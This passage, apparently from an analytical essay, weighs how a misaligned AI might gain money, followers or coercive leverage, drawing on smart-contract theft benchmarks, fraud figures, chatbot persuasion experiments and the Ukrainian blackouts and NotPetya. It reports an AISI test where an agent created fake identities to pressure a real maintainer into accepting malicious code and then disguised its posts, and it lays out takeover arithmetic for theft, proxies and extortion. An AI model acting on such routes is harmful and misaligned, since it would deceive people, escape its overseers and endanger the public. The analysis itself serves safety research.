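AI agents may already be good enough to carry out some of these thefts. In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues at Anthropic and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, published SCONE-bench, which tests how well AI agents can steal from smart contracts. These are programs on a blockchain that hold and move money without anyone approving each payment. The benchmark contains 405 contracts that attackers robbed between 2020 and 2025. The researchers gave each agent an hour with a contract on a private copy of the blockchain, so no real money was at risk. An attempt succeeded if the agent gained at least 0.1 of a coin.

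Ten models together robbed 207 of the 405 contracts and took $550.1 million in simulated money. But some models' training data may have included accounts of the original thefts, so the researchers looked separately at 34 contracts that attackers had robbed after the training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together succeeded on 19 of these, about 56%, and took up to $4.6 million. A year earlier, models had succeeded on only 2% and taken about $5,000. The amount taken had doubled roughly every 1.3 months.

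Agents can take no more than the test's contracts hold, so the total could not have passed the Bybit theft, though at that rate it would have done so in less than a year. Two of the 19 successful thefts accounted for 92% of the money. Xiao and colleagues found that the amount taken depended mainly on how much a contract held and had no clear connection with how complex the theft was. The $4.6 million is less than a quarter of 1% of the more than $2 billion that the US State Department says North Korea stole in 2025, as reported in Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). SCONE-bench leaves out thefts that depend on deceiving people or stealing passwords and keys, so it is weak evidence of whether an AI could rob a large exchange.

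The researchers also tested whether agents could find new thefts. They ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on copies of 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. Each agent found two that it could rob, for a total of $3,694. Running GPT-5 cost $3,476, which left a profit of $218.

A search of this kind pays if

$$pR > c,$$

where $p$ is the share of contracts that the agent can rob, $R$ is the average amount it takes from each, and $c$ is the cost of examining one contract. Here $p$ was 2 in 2,849, $R$ was $1,847 and $c$ was $1.22, so the agent earned about $1.30 for every $1.22 it spent. Cheaper or better models would widen the margin, and the models in this study are now more than a year old. Over four generations of Claude models, the amount of computation needed for a successful theft fell by about two-thirds or more.

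Competition would narrow the margin further. Four days after the agents found one of the flaws, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000. A well-meaning stranger rescued the money exposed by the other flaw. Contract owners can also use the same models to find flaws before launch. An AI would therefore compete with other thieves for flaws that defenders are trying to remove.

### Fraud as a source of income

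An AI could also deceive people into sending it money. In business email fraud, a criminal persuades a company to authorise a payment, for instance by posing as one of its suppliers. In 2024 METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do, estimated that a small share of this market would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

More recent figures make the size of the market plausible, but an AI would need a fairly large share of it. Mimecast, an email security company, cites FBI figures of $3.047 billion in losses across 24,768 cases in 2025. To earn a tenth of that, about $305 million, an AI would need to commit nearly seven successful frauds a day. It would also need accounts to receive the payments, and banks could close each one. The market is probably larger than these figures show, because some victims never report to the FBI.

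Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, estimated that AI-written fraudulent emails could earn more than $300 an hour in some scenarios, whereas the older kind often loses money. Kalfar (2026), in *$893M in Losses*, reports that the FBI received 22,364 complaints involving AI in 2025, with losses of nearly $893 million. As far as anyone knows, people used AI as a tool in those cases and kept the money. The cases show that fraud with AI can bring in sums like those in METR's forecast, but not that an AI could run the whole business and keep the proceeds for itself.

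An AI may find it harder to keep stolen money than to steal it. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents could complete some programming tasks that would take people weeks, but were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary. A thief needs those last three skills most once investigators start looking for the money. Newer models have appeared since June, and this gap could close.

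### How far an AI could follow North Korea

Stolen money is no scarcer than earned money, but it is harder to spend because many sellers will refuse it if they learn where it came from. Its main advantage is speed. The Bybit thieves took in a single theft a sum that a shopkeeping agent like Luna would need decades of steady growth to reach. How well a thief can defend the money depends on its form and on how hard others try to recover it.

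Small thefts may therefore suit an AI better than large ones. The FBI, several foreign police forces and an American court all became involved after the theft of $1.5 billion, but a theft of $1,000 from an obscure contract may go uninvestigated. An AI could spend modest sums on services delivered online, such as rented computers, advertising or work by freelancers who never meet their client. Factories and laboratories would be harder to buy. The $7.4 billion that North Korea stole in 2026 might pay for a chip factory, but the machinery suppliers would want to know the customer's identity and the installation site.

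North Korea has turned stolen cryptocurrency into weapons despite these problems, but it already had most of what it needed to make them. The UN Security Council first imposed sanctions over North Korea's nuclear programme in 2006, about ten years before the country's foreign intelligence agency set up a team to steal cryptocurrency. The stolen money helped to supply an arms industry that already had engineers, factories and test sites, all on territory where no foreign police force could make an arrest.

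Being a state also gives North Korea power over its helpers. It can send its citizens abroad to run front companies and punish those who keep the money. An AI would have to trust people who could steal from it with little fear of consequences. North Korea can also offer other governments more than cryptocurrency. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team has reported on arms transfers between North Korea and Russia and on Russia's training of North Korean troops.

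Other parts of the operation depend less on being a state. Many of the foreign traders and account holders presumably work for a fee, which an AI could also pay. North Korea's remote computer workers have found helpers even in the United States and Japan, whose governments are trying to stop them. An AI might therefore turn stolen coins into ordinary money. It would have more trouble receiving heavy goods and using them for years where police could visit.

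An AI could try to solve that problem by offering its skill at theft to a government that already has land and factories, in exchange for protection and access to industry. But the government would own the factories and decide what they made, and it could turn against the AI once it no longer needed the money. Even North Korea has gained little general influence from its thefts. It has spent much of the money on weapons, which Baldwin counts among the harder resources to exchange for anything else.

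## Changing minds: experiments on political persuasion by chatbots

An AI with money can pay people to work for it, but votes and loyalty are harder to buy. A persuasive AI might win them through conversation. Two experiments from 2026 give very different impressions of how well this would work. In one, chatbots changed people's minds more than championship debaters did. In the other, a chatbot slipped arguments about a policy into everyday conversations for eight weeks, and its users' views hardly changed. Participants in the first experiment had agreed to a conversation and sat through it, whereas those in the second were using the chatbot for other things, and many never saw the arguments.

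### How persuasive a chatbot can be

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* in December 2025, reports some of the largest experiments on the subject. Nearly 77,000 UK adults took part. They rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models that tried to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and covered 707 issues. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

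Compared with the control group, people who talked to the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved 11.8 points towards the model's side. GPT-4.5 moved people by 10.5 points and Grok 3 by 9.1. People who read a 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved about two-thirds as far as people who talked to it.

The researchers then looked for what made a model more persuasive.

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.4 |
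| Training a model with ten times as much computation | 1.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Picking the most promising of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | 3.5 |

The researchers trained a separate model to predict which draft reply would change the user's opinion most, and used it to pick replies. This made a small version of Llama, a model anyone can download, about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so an AI wouldn't need a giant data centre to argue well. The results also give little support to the common fear that AI will persuade people by tailoring its arguments to each of them.

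The more persuasive models changed minds mostly by making many factual claims. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a gain in persuasion of about 0.3 points. Of more than 466,000 claims, 81% were accurate, but accuracy fell as models became more persuasive. When the researchers told the March version of GPT-4o to use facts, the accurate share of its claims dropped from 78% to 62%. The false claims seem to have been a by-product, since a model told to make things up produced more of them but was no more persuasive. A misaligned AI would therefore gain little from lying, at least in conversations like these.

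*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature* the same month, describes four experiments on the American presidential election of 2024, the Canadian and Polish elections of 2025, and a Massachusetts vote on legalising psychedelic drugs. In the election experiments, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. The conversations ran for three to five rounds.

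In the American experiment, a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved voters on the opposing side by about ten points. These effects are larger than those of typical video advertisements. The American effect may be smaller because most voters had made up their minds about Donald Trump years earlier. Nature Asia points out that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. Chatbots in a real campaign might therefore be more or less persuasive.

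Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) later tested newer models against stronger opponents in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They recruited 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The models used across the study included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The AI systems beat the debaters by 4.6 points and professional canvassers (with a median of about 10,000 career conversations) by 5.9 points. None of the 275 people assessed in the first two experiments matched the AI average.

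Speed explains much of the AI systems' lead over human debaters. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI systems produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the best-prepared debaters disappeared. An AI that had to speak at a meeting would lose most of that advantage, though spoken persuasion may differ from text in other ways.

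### Whether people stay persuaded and act

A change in a survey answer gives an AI no power unless it lasts and the person acts on it. About 40% of GPT-4o's effect in the UK experiments remained after a month, and Lin and colleagues found that about a third of the effect they measured remained after a similar time. In the longest follow-up, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months after the conversations and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Repeated conversations might renew the AI's effect, but it is not yet known whether they would add to it.

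In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots can also get people to act, using eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants who agreed to sign had to go to another website and enter their name and email address. A conversation with a persuasive chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

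Changing people's minds and getting them to act were separate skills. The chatbot versions that changed opinions most weren't the ones that collected the most petition signatures. Presenting facts was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures, though it still worked. The chatbots changed opinions mainly among people who disagreed with a petition, and got signatures mainly from people who already supported it.

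This suggests that an AI looking for helpers would do better recruiting people who already share one of its aims than converting opponents. But signing a petition takes only a minute or two. In the contest with canvassers, chatbots also got people to give more of a £1 bonus to charity, but that effect was gone about four and a half months later. Nobody has shown that a ten-minute conversation can get a stranger to take a serious risk, such as opening a bank account for an AI.

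### Whether the arguments reach anyone

Survey experiments guarantee the chatbot an audience because the researchers pay people to listen. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion without that guarantee. The researchers built an AI assistant and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After users had spent four weeks getting to know the assistant, the researchers secretly told it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Other users had an ordinary assistant for the same eight weeks, and some of them then had a single, openly persuasive chat on the subject.

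The hidden campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread), compared with 0.36 for the single open chat. If the question had been on a ballot, the researchers estimate that the hidden campaign would have shifted the vote by about one percentage point and the open chat by 21. The one-point estimate is so uncertain that the true effect could be zero.

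Few users saw the argument often. After five weeks, only a third had seen basic income mentioned, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. Even then, 40% of users never saw it mentioned. The assistant raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, although the researchers had chosen the subject because it touches on jobs and money. Abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations.

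The hidden campaign's weak effect was only partly due to how rarely users saw the argument. Users whose earlier conversations had offered more openings saw it more than twice as often, but they were no more persuaded. A passing mention of basic income, with a median of 54 words, is a weak substitute for a proper argument. The comparison with the open chat is a little unfair to the hidden campaign, because the researchers measured the open chat's effect within minutes, while many users had last seen the hidden argument days or weeks before the final survey. Among users with an opening in the last 24 hours, the hidden campaign's effect was about 0.1 standard deviations, still less than a third of the open chat's.

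Users who received the hidden campaign were also slightly more likely to call the assistant biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company, or a misaligned model, could make the arguments longer and more frequent, but people would notice sooner. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about subjects such as baseball, and newspapers reported it within days.

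Reach is therefore a separate asset from persuasive skill, and a scarcer one. An AI that had copied itself onto rented computers would start with no audience. It would have to get past the identity checks on messaging services and social networks, and then hold people's attention. A misaligned model behind one of the largest AI assistants, which already have more than a billion users, would have an audience from the first day.

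But the developer controls access to that audience and can retrain or replace the model overnight. Persuasion also leaves evidence in the model's answers. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could ask a chatbot the same questions at intervals and look for changes. This should work well for detecting a new slant, but less well for one the model has had since release, because auditors would have no earlier answers for comparison.

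Users may object to losing a model they like. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 and brought it back within days after protests, some from users who had grown attached to it. OpenAI withdrew it again in February 2026, so the protests delayed its removal by only about six months, even though OpenAI had no strong reason to remove it. Evidence that the model was manipulating people would have given OpenAI a strong reason.

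### When a small shift matters

The effect of a campaign on a whole electorate depends on the share of voters it reaches ($r$), how far it moves them ($s$) and how much of the change lasts until the vote ($d$):

$$\text{overall shift} = r \times s \times d.$$

In a hypothetical example, a chatbot reaches 10% of voters and shifts their opinions by 2 points, and 40% of the change lasts. Average opinion across the electorate then shifts by 0.10 × 2 × 0.40 = 0.08 points. Equating that with 0.08 percentage points of votes is generous, because many people who warm to a candidate still vote for another.

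A shift of 0.08 percentage points would make no difference in most elections, but it could in the closest ones. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of about six million. A shift of that size there would have been about 4,800 votes. But an AI would have to identify such a contest in advance, or campaign in many at once and risk discovery in each. Its side would also have to be the only one with a persuasive chatbot, or at least the one whose chatbot reached more voters.

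Small persuasive effects matter more when few people decide. If a committee of nine is split five to four, an AI needs to change only one member's mind to reverse the result.

### Helping a few ambitious people rise

An AI might therefore concentrate on a handful of people who could gain power on its behalf. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* describes a dispute between its author and a friend about whether this would work. The friend believes the market for power is close to efficient, in that rivals and institutions respond to anyone who finds a new way of gaining it. A computer may have no defence against a new attack, but people notice when something odd is happening and adapt.

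The author replies that Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte took over countries anyway. A sufficiently capable AI could pick out ambitious people and help them do the same. Most would fail, but the AI could back many at once and give more help to those who made progress. It could also wait for a crisis, as Lenin did, or try to cause one.

The arithmetic of backing many people looks promising at first. If each of $n$ people has an independent chance $p$ of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

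$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If 100 people each had a 1% chance of success (an invented figure), the AI would have a 63% chance of at least one success. But if each also had a 1% chance of exposing the scheme, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did. Their chances of success also wouldn't be independent, as the 63% figure assumes, because they would all be relying on the same AI and the exposure of one would throw suspicion on the rest.

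History gives some support to both sides. Rivals did respond to Bonaparte and Hitler, but foreign armies took about 15 and 12 years to remove them, and enormous numbers of people died. Lenin died in office, and his party ruled until 1991. Adaptation that slow would not count as containment. On the other hand, these are three of the most successful power-seekers in modern history, and for each of them, many others failed.

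The careers of dictators are also poor evidence that anyone could have controlled them. In April 1917 the German government arranged for Lenin to travel home to Russia from exile in Switzerland, hoping that he would weaken an enemy. By November he was in power, and the following March he made peace on Germany's terms, which was the concession the Germans most wanted. But they could not control him afterwards, and he was soon encouraging revolution in Germany itself.

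An AI might keep a better hold on its proxy if the proxy still needed it. According to the essay, AI surveillance will probably help future dictators control their subordinates. A dictator would find it hard to dismiss an AI that ran this surveillance. But other AI systems could presumably do the same job, so the dictator could look for a replacement, as with an official who has become too powerful.

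The recent experiments offer some evidence on the friend's claim that people adapt. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave 43 of their debaters eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, study their old conversations and see what the AI would have written in their place. They improved by about one point, which could have been chance, and they still lost. Individuals may not be able to overcome the AI's advantage through training.

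Rivals in the real world have the easier option of using AI too, which the researchers had prevented by disabling copy and paste. When both sides have a good chatbot, neither should gain much advantage from greater skill. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the advantage might then pass to the companies that supply the models, because they can decide which positions a model will argue for. A misaligned model could do something similar by arguing well for one client and slightly less well for another. Clients who suspected this could switch suppliers, but that would help only if the new model did not share the same slant.

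The friend's argument is therefore stronger for elections and other public contests, where opponents can see what is happening and have tools of their own, while the author's is stronger where a few people decide in private. The essay names the heads of AI companies as the most obvious targets, because one of them could give an AI access to the company's software and its hundreds of millions of users. No experiment comes close to testing whether an AI could persuade someone in that position. Participants in the persuasion studies talked with a chatbot for about ten minutes, whereas an executive might consult the same AI every day for years. An executive also has colleagues and a board who might object, but they could be taking advice from the same model.

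### An AI that put pressure on one person

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to persuade a particular person, although it wanted only something small. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well agents could solve a cybersecurity exercise in which each had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had deliberately left the agents with internet access and switched off the filters that normally block misuse.

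One agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, looked for help outside the simulation and tried to get malicious code into a real software project that other people use. It needed approval from the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The agent researched the people who ran the project, created several false identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, quotes the agent's reply to a maintainer: "I don't think your warning is fair".

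The maintainer refused to approve the code. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its systems and stopped every run within about an hour. The institute then worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agent had left behind and warn the users it had contacted. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

This episode was part of a wider test in which AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unauthorised actions in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise by permitted means, but it behaved the same way in some runs without that mistake.

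It is unclear whether the agent understood that the maintainer was real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were part of the test. But it also often attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results with models from other companies.

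The incident is better evidence of the agent's willingness to manipulate people than of its skill at doing so. The agent had no supporters, so it invented a few to try to sway the maintainer, whose decision was the only one that mattered. Unlike most participants in persuasion experiments, the maintainer had the expertise to judge the code and a duty to check it. Even so, AISI judged that the margin was narrow in several cases and that safety had depended on people being alert. A tired or less careful maintainer might have given in, and a future agent could approach a thousand projects at once.

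### An audience as a foothold

Persuasive skill is no longer scarce, because people who want to influence an election can rent a model that argues better than a champion debater, and so can their opponents. A large audience that trusts its source is much scarcer, since only a few companies have an assistant with hundreds of millions of users. But those users could switch to another chatbot in a minute, and the voters in Velez and colleagues' experiment became slightly more inclined to switch after only a mild hidden campaign.

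An audience is also difficult for an AI to keep. The developer of an assistant can cut its model off from every user at once, and a social network can delete false accounts when it finds them. Changes in opinion outlast the account that caused them, but mostly fade within a year. A small group of committed followers would be more durable. Deleting the model would not remove them, and they might hide copies of it or campaign for its return.

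Followers can vote, give money, sign contracts and carry boxes, so an AI with an audience could in principle get almost anything done that people can do. It could also use followers as the human intermediaries it needs for many other conversion steps. Winning followers takes more work than paying suppliers, though, because an AI has to persuade its helpers one at a time and keep them persuaded. So far, chatbots have persuaded strangers to sign a petition or give up part of a £1 bonus, which are small commitments compared with the other things a follower could do.

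## Disrupting power and freight: the Ukrainian blackouts and the Maersk shutdown

An AI that could neither pay people nor win them over might try to threaten them instead. Electricity and freight look like promising targets, because few people can do without them for long. Hackers cut off power to parts of Ukraine in 2015 and 2016. In 2017 a destructive program paralysed much of Maersk, then the world's largest container shipping company. These attacks caused a great deal of disruption, but it is hard to identify anything the attackers gained.

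Discussions of such attacks often conflate access, stopping power and coercion. An intruder has access if it can get into a system and give it commands. It has stopping power if it can shut down a service that the operators cannot quickly restart. It can coerce people if they will do what it wants in order to prevent or end a stoppage. An intruder can have access without stopping power, and can have both without being able to coerce anyone.

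### The blackouts of 2015 and 2016

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, cyberattacks on three regional electricity companies in Ukraine cut power to about 225,000 customers. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) calls these the first publicly acknowledged cyberattacks to cause power cuts. SANS trains security specialists, and North American electricity companies share warnings through E-ISAC.

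The companies' staff went to the substations and switched the power back on by hand. SANS reported soon afterwards that this took between three and six hours. One company lost 30 substations and had reconnected all its customers by seven that evening, about three and a half hours after the attack began.

SANS and E-ISAC rate the effect on Ukraine's power system as low, because only a small share of consumers lost power, and not for long. The power companies fared much worse, going without automated control for almost a year, according to Lee and Conway's *Ten Years After Ukraine’s Power Grid Cyberattack*. Lee and Conway, who both helped investigate the attack, object to treating the six-hour recovery as a defensive success. They believe power was restored because Ukrainian operators still knew how to run a grid by hand.

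The second attack cut off power to part of Kyiv just before midnight on 17 December 2016. The city lost about a fifth of the power it was using at that hour, according to the BBC's *Ukraine power cut 'was cyber-attack'*. Tucker's *Ukrainian Power Company “99% Certain” Blackout Result of Cyber Attack* puts the number of people affected at between 100,000 and 200,000. Engineers again switched to manual control. They began restoring power within 30 minutes and finished in about an hour and a quarter, the grid operator's director said in IBTimes UK's *Ukraine investigates possible cyberattack on power grid in Kiev*.

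The second blackout was shorter even though the attackers had better tools. Lee and Conway estimate that the 2015 attack took 20 people 45 minutes, and that by 2016 the same group had software that could do such work in 45 seconds. Joe Slowik of the security company Dragos concluded that the attackers had meant to damage equipment in 2016, which could have extended the outage to months. SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage* reports that errors in their software stopped them, though other safeguards might have prevented the damage anyway. If Slowik is right, the quick recovery in 2016 was partly due to the attackers' mistakes and is weak evidence about what a more careful attacker could do.

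### What the attacker gained in Ukraine

Ukraine and its allies blame Russia for both blackouts. Neither attack came with a public demand that Ukraine could concede to. Russia may have wanted to frighten people or rehearse for a larger attack, and those benefits are hard to measure. But Ukraine did not move closer to Russia. Its grid operator agreed terms for joining the European electricity network in June 2017, and the grid joined in March 2022.

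In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer attributes such disappointing results to a trade-off between the speed, intensity and control of a cyber operation. An attacker who hurries will probably achieve a weaker effect or lose control of it, while a strong and precise effect takes long preparation. According to a Lawfare review of his work, the attacks on Ukraine's grid took enormous effort and had very little impact. *There Is No Cyber ‘Shock and Awe’*, in War on the Rocks, reports that most of the five major Russian operations it discusses, which include sabotage and election interference, made no measurable contribution to Russia's strategic goals.

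A shortage of targets does not explain well why cyber coercion failed in the war. An article published by Russia Matters counts the two grid attacks as evidence against that explanation, since they showed that targets existed.

Much greater damage did not make Ukraine submit either. From October 2022, Russia attacked Ukraine's power stations and substations with missiles and drones, and millions of people went without electricity for hours a day. Ukraine fought on through that winter and the next. A country that believes it is fighting for its survival will put up with more than most victims, so an AI might find a company or a city easier to intimidate.

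### How Maersk stopped and restarted

The NotPetya program struck Maersk on 27 June 2017. It spread from Ukraine to companies in many countries and made their computers unusable. In February 2018, the United States and Britain publicly blamed Russia, and the White House warned of "international consequences" (Meyer, 2018, *Russia Blamed for ‘Costliest Cyberattack in History’*).

WIRED's *The Untold Story Of NotPetya, The Most Devastating Cyberattack In History* (2018) gives the fullest account of the Maersk shutdown. Cargo stopped moving at 17 of Maersk's 76 port terminals, from Los Angeles to Mumbai. The ships' computers still worked, but the terminals had lost the software they used to see what each ship was carrying. For several days Maersk couldn't take bookings through its website. In New Jersey, lorries queued for miles outside the terminal gate until police told the drivers to leave.

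Maersk told investors that the affected terminals were unable to move cargo for up to two days, which looks too low for the worst cases. The Los Angeles Times' *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million and disrupted operations* (2017) reports this claim but also states that the company's Los Angeles terminal was closed from 27 June to 1 July. Port Strategy's *APMT terminals re-open after cyber crash* reports that one Rotterdam terminal was not expected to handle ships and trains again until 6 July.

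Maersk then had to rebuild almost its entire computer network. Its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said staff installed 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, a job he would normally expect to take six months (Shepherd, *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*). WIRED found that some employees kept working day and night for nearly two months. The recovery also depended on luck, because NotPetya had wiped all but one copy of the data that determined who could use which part of the network. The last copy was on a machine in Ghana that a power cut had disconnected before the attack, and employees flew it to London.

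Meanwhile, much of the cargo took other routes. MSC, a shipping company that shared routes with Maersk, diverted several vessels to other terminals (MSC, *Customer Update*, 2017). A port near Mumbai moved containers from two ships to a neighbouring terminal, while a rival operator reportedly handled 5,000 more (The Maritime Executive, *Competing Terminals Handle APM Cargoes After Cyberattack*). Maersk also had a second Indian port, Pipavav, that could replace the disabled terminal, according to UNCTAD's *Case Study 16*. Elsewhere, employees taped paper documents to containers and took orders over WhatsApp.

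These measures kept most of the trade moving. Snabe estimated that Maersk's volume fell by only about 20%. That roughly matches FreightWaves' *Maersk*, which reports a loss of 70,000 standard containers over two weeks. Maersk was carrying about 2.7 million a quarter, or roughly 415,000 every two weeks, so the loss was about 17%. The company's chief executive did not expect to lose any customers in the long run.

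Snabe later estimated that the attack cost Maersk between $250 million and $300 million. Part of that went to customers whose goods were stranded, including one who received about a million dollars for a chartered jet. Lorry firms near the New Jersey terminal lost tens of millions of dollars without compensation, the head of their association estimated. NotPetya did more than $10 billion of damage across all its victims, according to a White House assessment.

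Russia's aims in the attack are still disputed. Security specialists in Kyiv told WIRED that the attackers were partly trying to destroy evidence of earlier spying. Craig Williams of Cisco, the network equipment maker, thought they meant to punish companies for doing business in Ukraine. Lawfare describes the worldwide damage as a mistake, which fits Maschmeyer's argument that speed and intensity reduce an attacker's control. Russia also faced little punishment. American sanctions came eight months later and covered several other grievances too.

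### Whether recovery has become easier

On 29 December 2025, hackers attacked more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, along with a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million people. The Polish government suspected Russia. Operators could no longer monitor or control the farms remotely, but the farms kept generating, and nobody lost electricity or heating. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency response team, judged that the grid would have remained stable even if all the farms had stopped.

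The electricity supply was easier to protect than in Ukraine ten years earlier, because no single wind farm matters much. Repairs were in some ways harder, because they meant replacing control equipment the attackers had ruined at sites scattered across the country, many with no permanent staff. Lee and Conway also point out that many power stations and factories now use the same equipment, so the same attack can work in many places, whereas attackers once had to prepare for each one separately. On this evidence, a company can probably restore power about as quickly as before, but may need longer to regain normal control.

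How long an outage lasts depends heavily on whether equipment is damaged. On 28 April 2025, an accident cut power to almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal. The equipment was largely intact, and operators had restored nearly all power by the next morning. In December 2022, attackers damaged two substations in Moore County, North Carolina. Only about 45,000 customers lost power, but some went without it for four days.

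A shortage of spare transformers can make a blackout last much longer. In the mid-2020s, utilities often waited two years or more for a large transformer. Losing one rarely causes a long blackout, because utilities keep some spares and can route electricity around a damaged site. But a country that lost dozens at once would soon run out of spares and alternative routes.

Utilities also need operators who can restore power by hand. SANS warned after the first Ukrainian attack that utilities more dependent on automation might be unable to restore large parts of their systems this way. A company that retires its experienced operators, or never sends new ones out to a substation, may not discover that it lacks this ability until an outage.

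### The limit on a threat

An attacker's leverage depends on what the victim would lose by refusing. Suppose that a stoppage does $h$ dollars of harm a day and that the operators need $D$ days to regain control. The attacker's leverage $L$ then has a rough upper limit:

$$L \le h \times D.$$

To use invented figures, suppose a stoppage does $50 million of harm a day. If recovery takes two days, the operator has no reason to hand over anything worth more than $100 million to end the stoppage. If recovery takes sixty days, that limit rises to $3 billion. An attacker can therefore gain as much from delaying repairs as from doing more harm each day.

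Victims should usually concede much less than the limit. The attacker's leverage shrinks as repairs go on, so 45 days into a 60-day recovery the same operator has only $750 million left to lose. Paying is also worth only a quarter as much to the operator if it sees a one-in-four chance that the attacker will keep its word.

NotPetya is an extreme case of a threat with no believable promise to undo the damage in return for payment. Messages on the locked screens demanded $300 in bitcoin per machine. For Maersk's 45,000 PCs, that would have been $13.5 million, about a twentieth of what the attack cost the company. Maersk would have had every reason to pay if payment had worked. But nobody could unlock the machines, so the attackers had nothing to offer in return, even though they could halt operations on a huge scale.

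Criminals did better in May 2021, when an attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down the largest fuel pipeline in the United States for several days. The company paid about $4.4 million but then relied largely on its own backups, because the tool the criminals supplied was too slow. The attackers had coerced their victim, but they gained only money, and the US Justice Department recovered about $2.3 million of it a month later.

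Some circumstances raise the limit. Daily harm often grows during an outage as food spoils and hospitals run out of generator fuel, so a long outage can be worse than the multiplication suggests. Attacking many places at once does more harm each day and also delays recovery, because the victims compete for the same repair crews and spare parts. An attacker that could not be shut out might threaten one stoppage after another, although a victim who expected this would have less reason to pay to end any one of them.

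An AI's leverage also depends on who bears the harm. In a blackout, an electricity company loses sales, but most of the losses fall on its customers, just as the lorry drivers in New Jersey suffered from a decision they had no part in. An AI would have more leverage over a government than over the company, because a government has to answer to everyone affected. But governments also worry that giving in once will invite more threats, and may refuse even when conceding would do less harm.

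A concession may not last, either, because a minister who signs a decree under threat can cancel it once the power is back. An attacker should therefore prefer gains that the victim can't take back, such as secret information or cryptocurrency that no issuer can freeze. Broad influence over society consists mostly of offices, laws and contracts, which people can revoke.

### An AI needs the grid too

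AI systems run in data centres that use a great deal of electricity, so an AI that threatened the grid would threaten its own power supply. It would also depend on the people who repair the power lines and replace broken machines. Attackers do sometimes harm their own side, as when NotPetya spread back to Russia and struck Rosneft, the state oil company.

An AI's dependence on electricity gives it a reason not to destroy the grid everywhere, but no strong reason to spare any particular city. Data centres have backup power, commonly diesel generators with enough fuel for a day or two, and some of the newest have their own gas turbines. An AI could also disrupt supply selectively. The Ukrainian blackouts were local, and an AI with copies in several countries could cut off a region where it had none.

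Neither reply removes the difficulty. Generators need more diesel after a day or two, and it arrives by lorry. Selective disruption requires control, and Maschmeyer argues that attackers gain control only by giving up speed or intensity. Modern War Institute's *The Myth of Cyberwar and the Realities of Subversion* adds that intruders never fully control a system and seldom know all of its design, so their actions may have unintended effects. An AI might be better at this than people are, since it could study a network patiently and at little cost, but it would still have trouble predicting how a grid will behave in untested conditions.

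This dependence also lets people threaten the AI in return. A 2025 Texas law lets the grid operator have large new data centres disconnected in an emergency. Authorities could likewise disconnect a misaligned AI if they knew where it was running, and a public demand from the AI would give them a reason to look. Disconnection is less useful against an AI with hidden copies in many data centres.

### How far AI agents can get into a network

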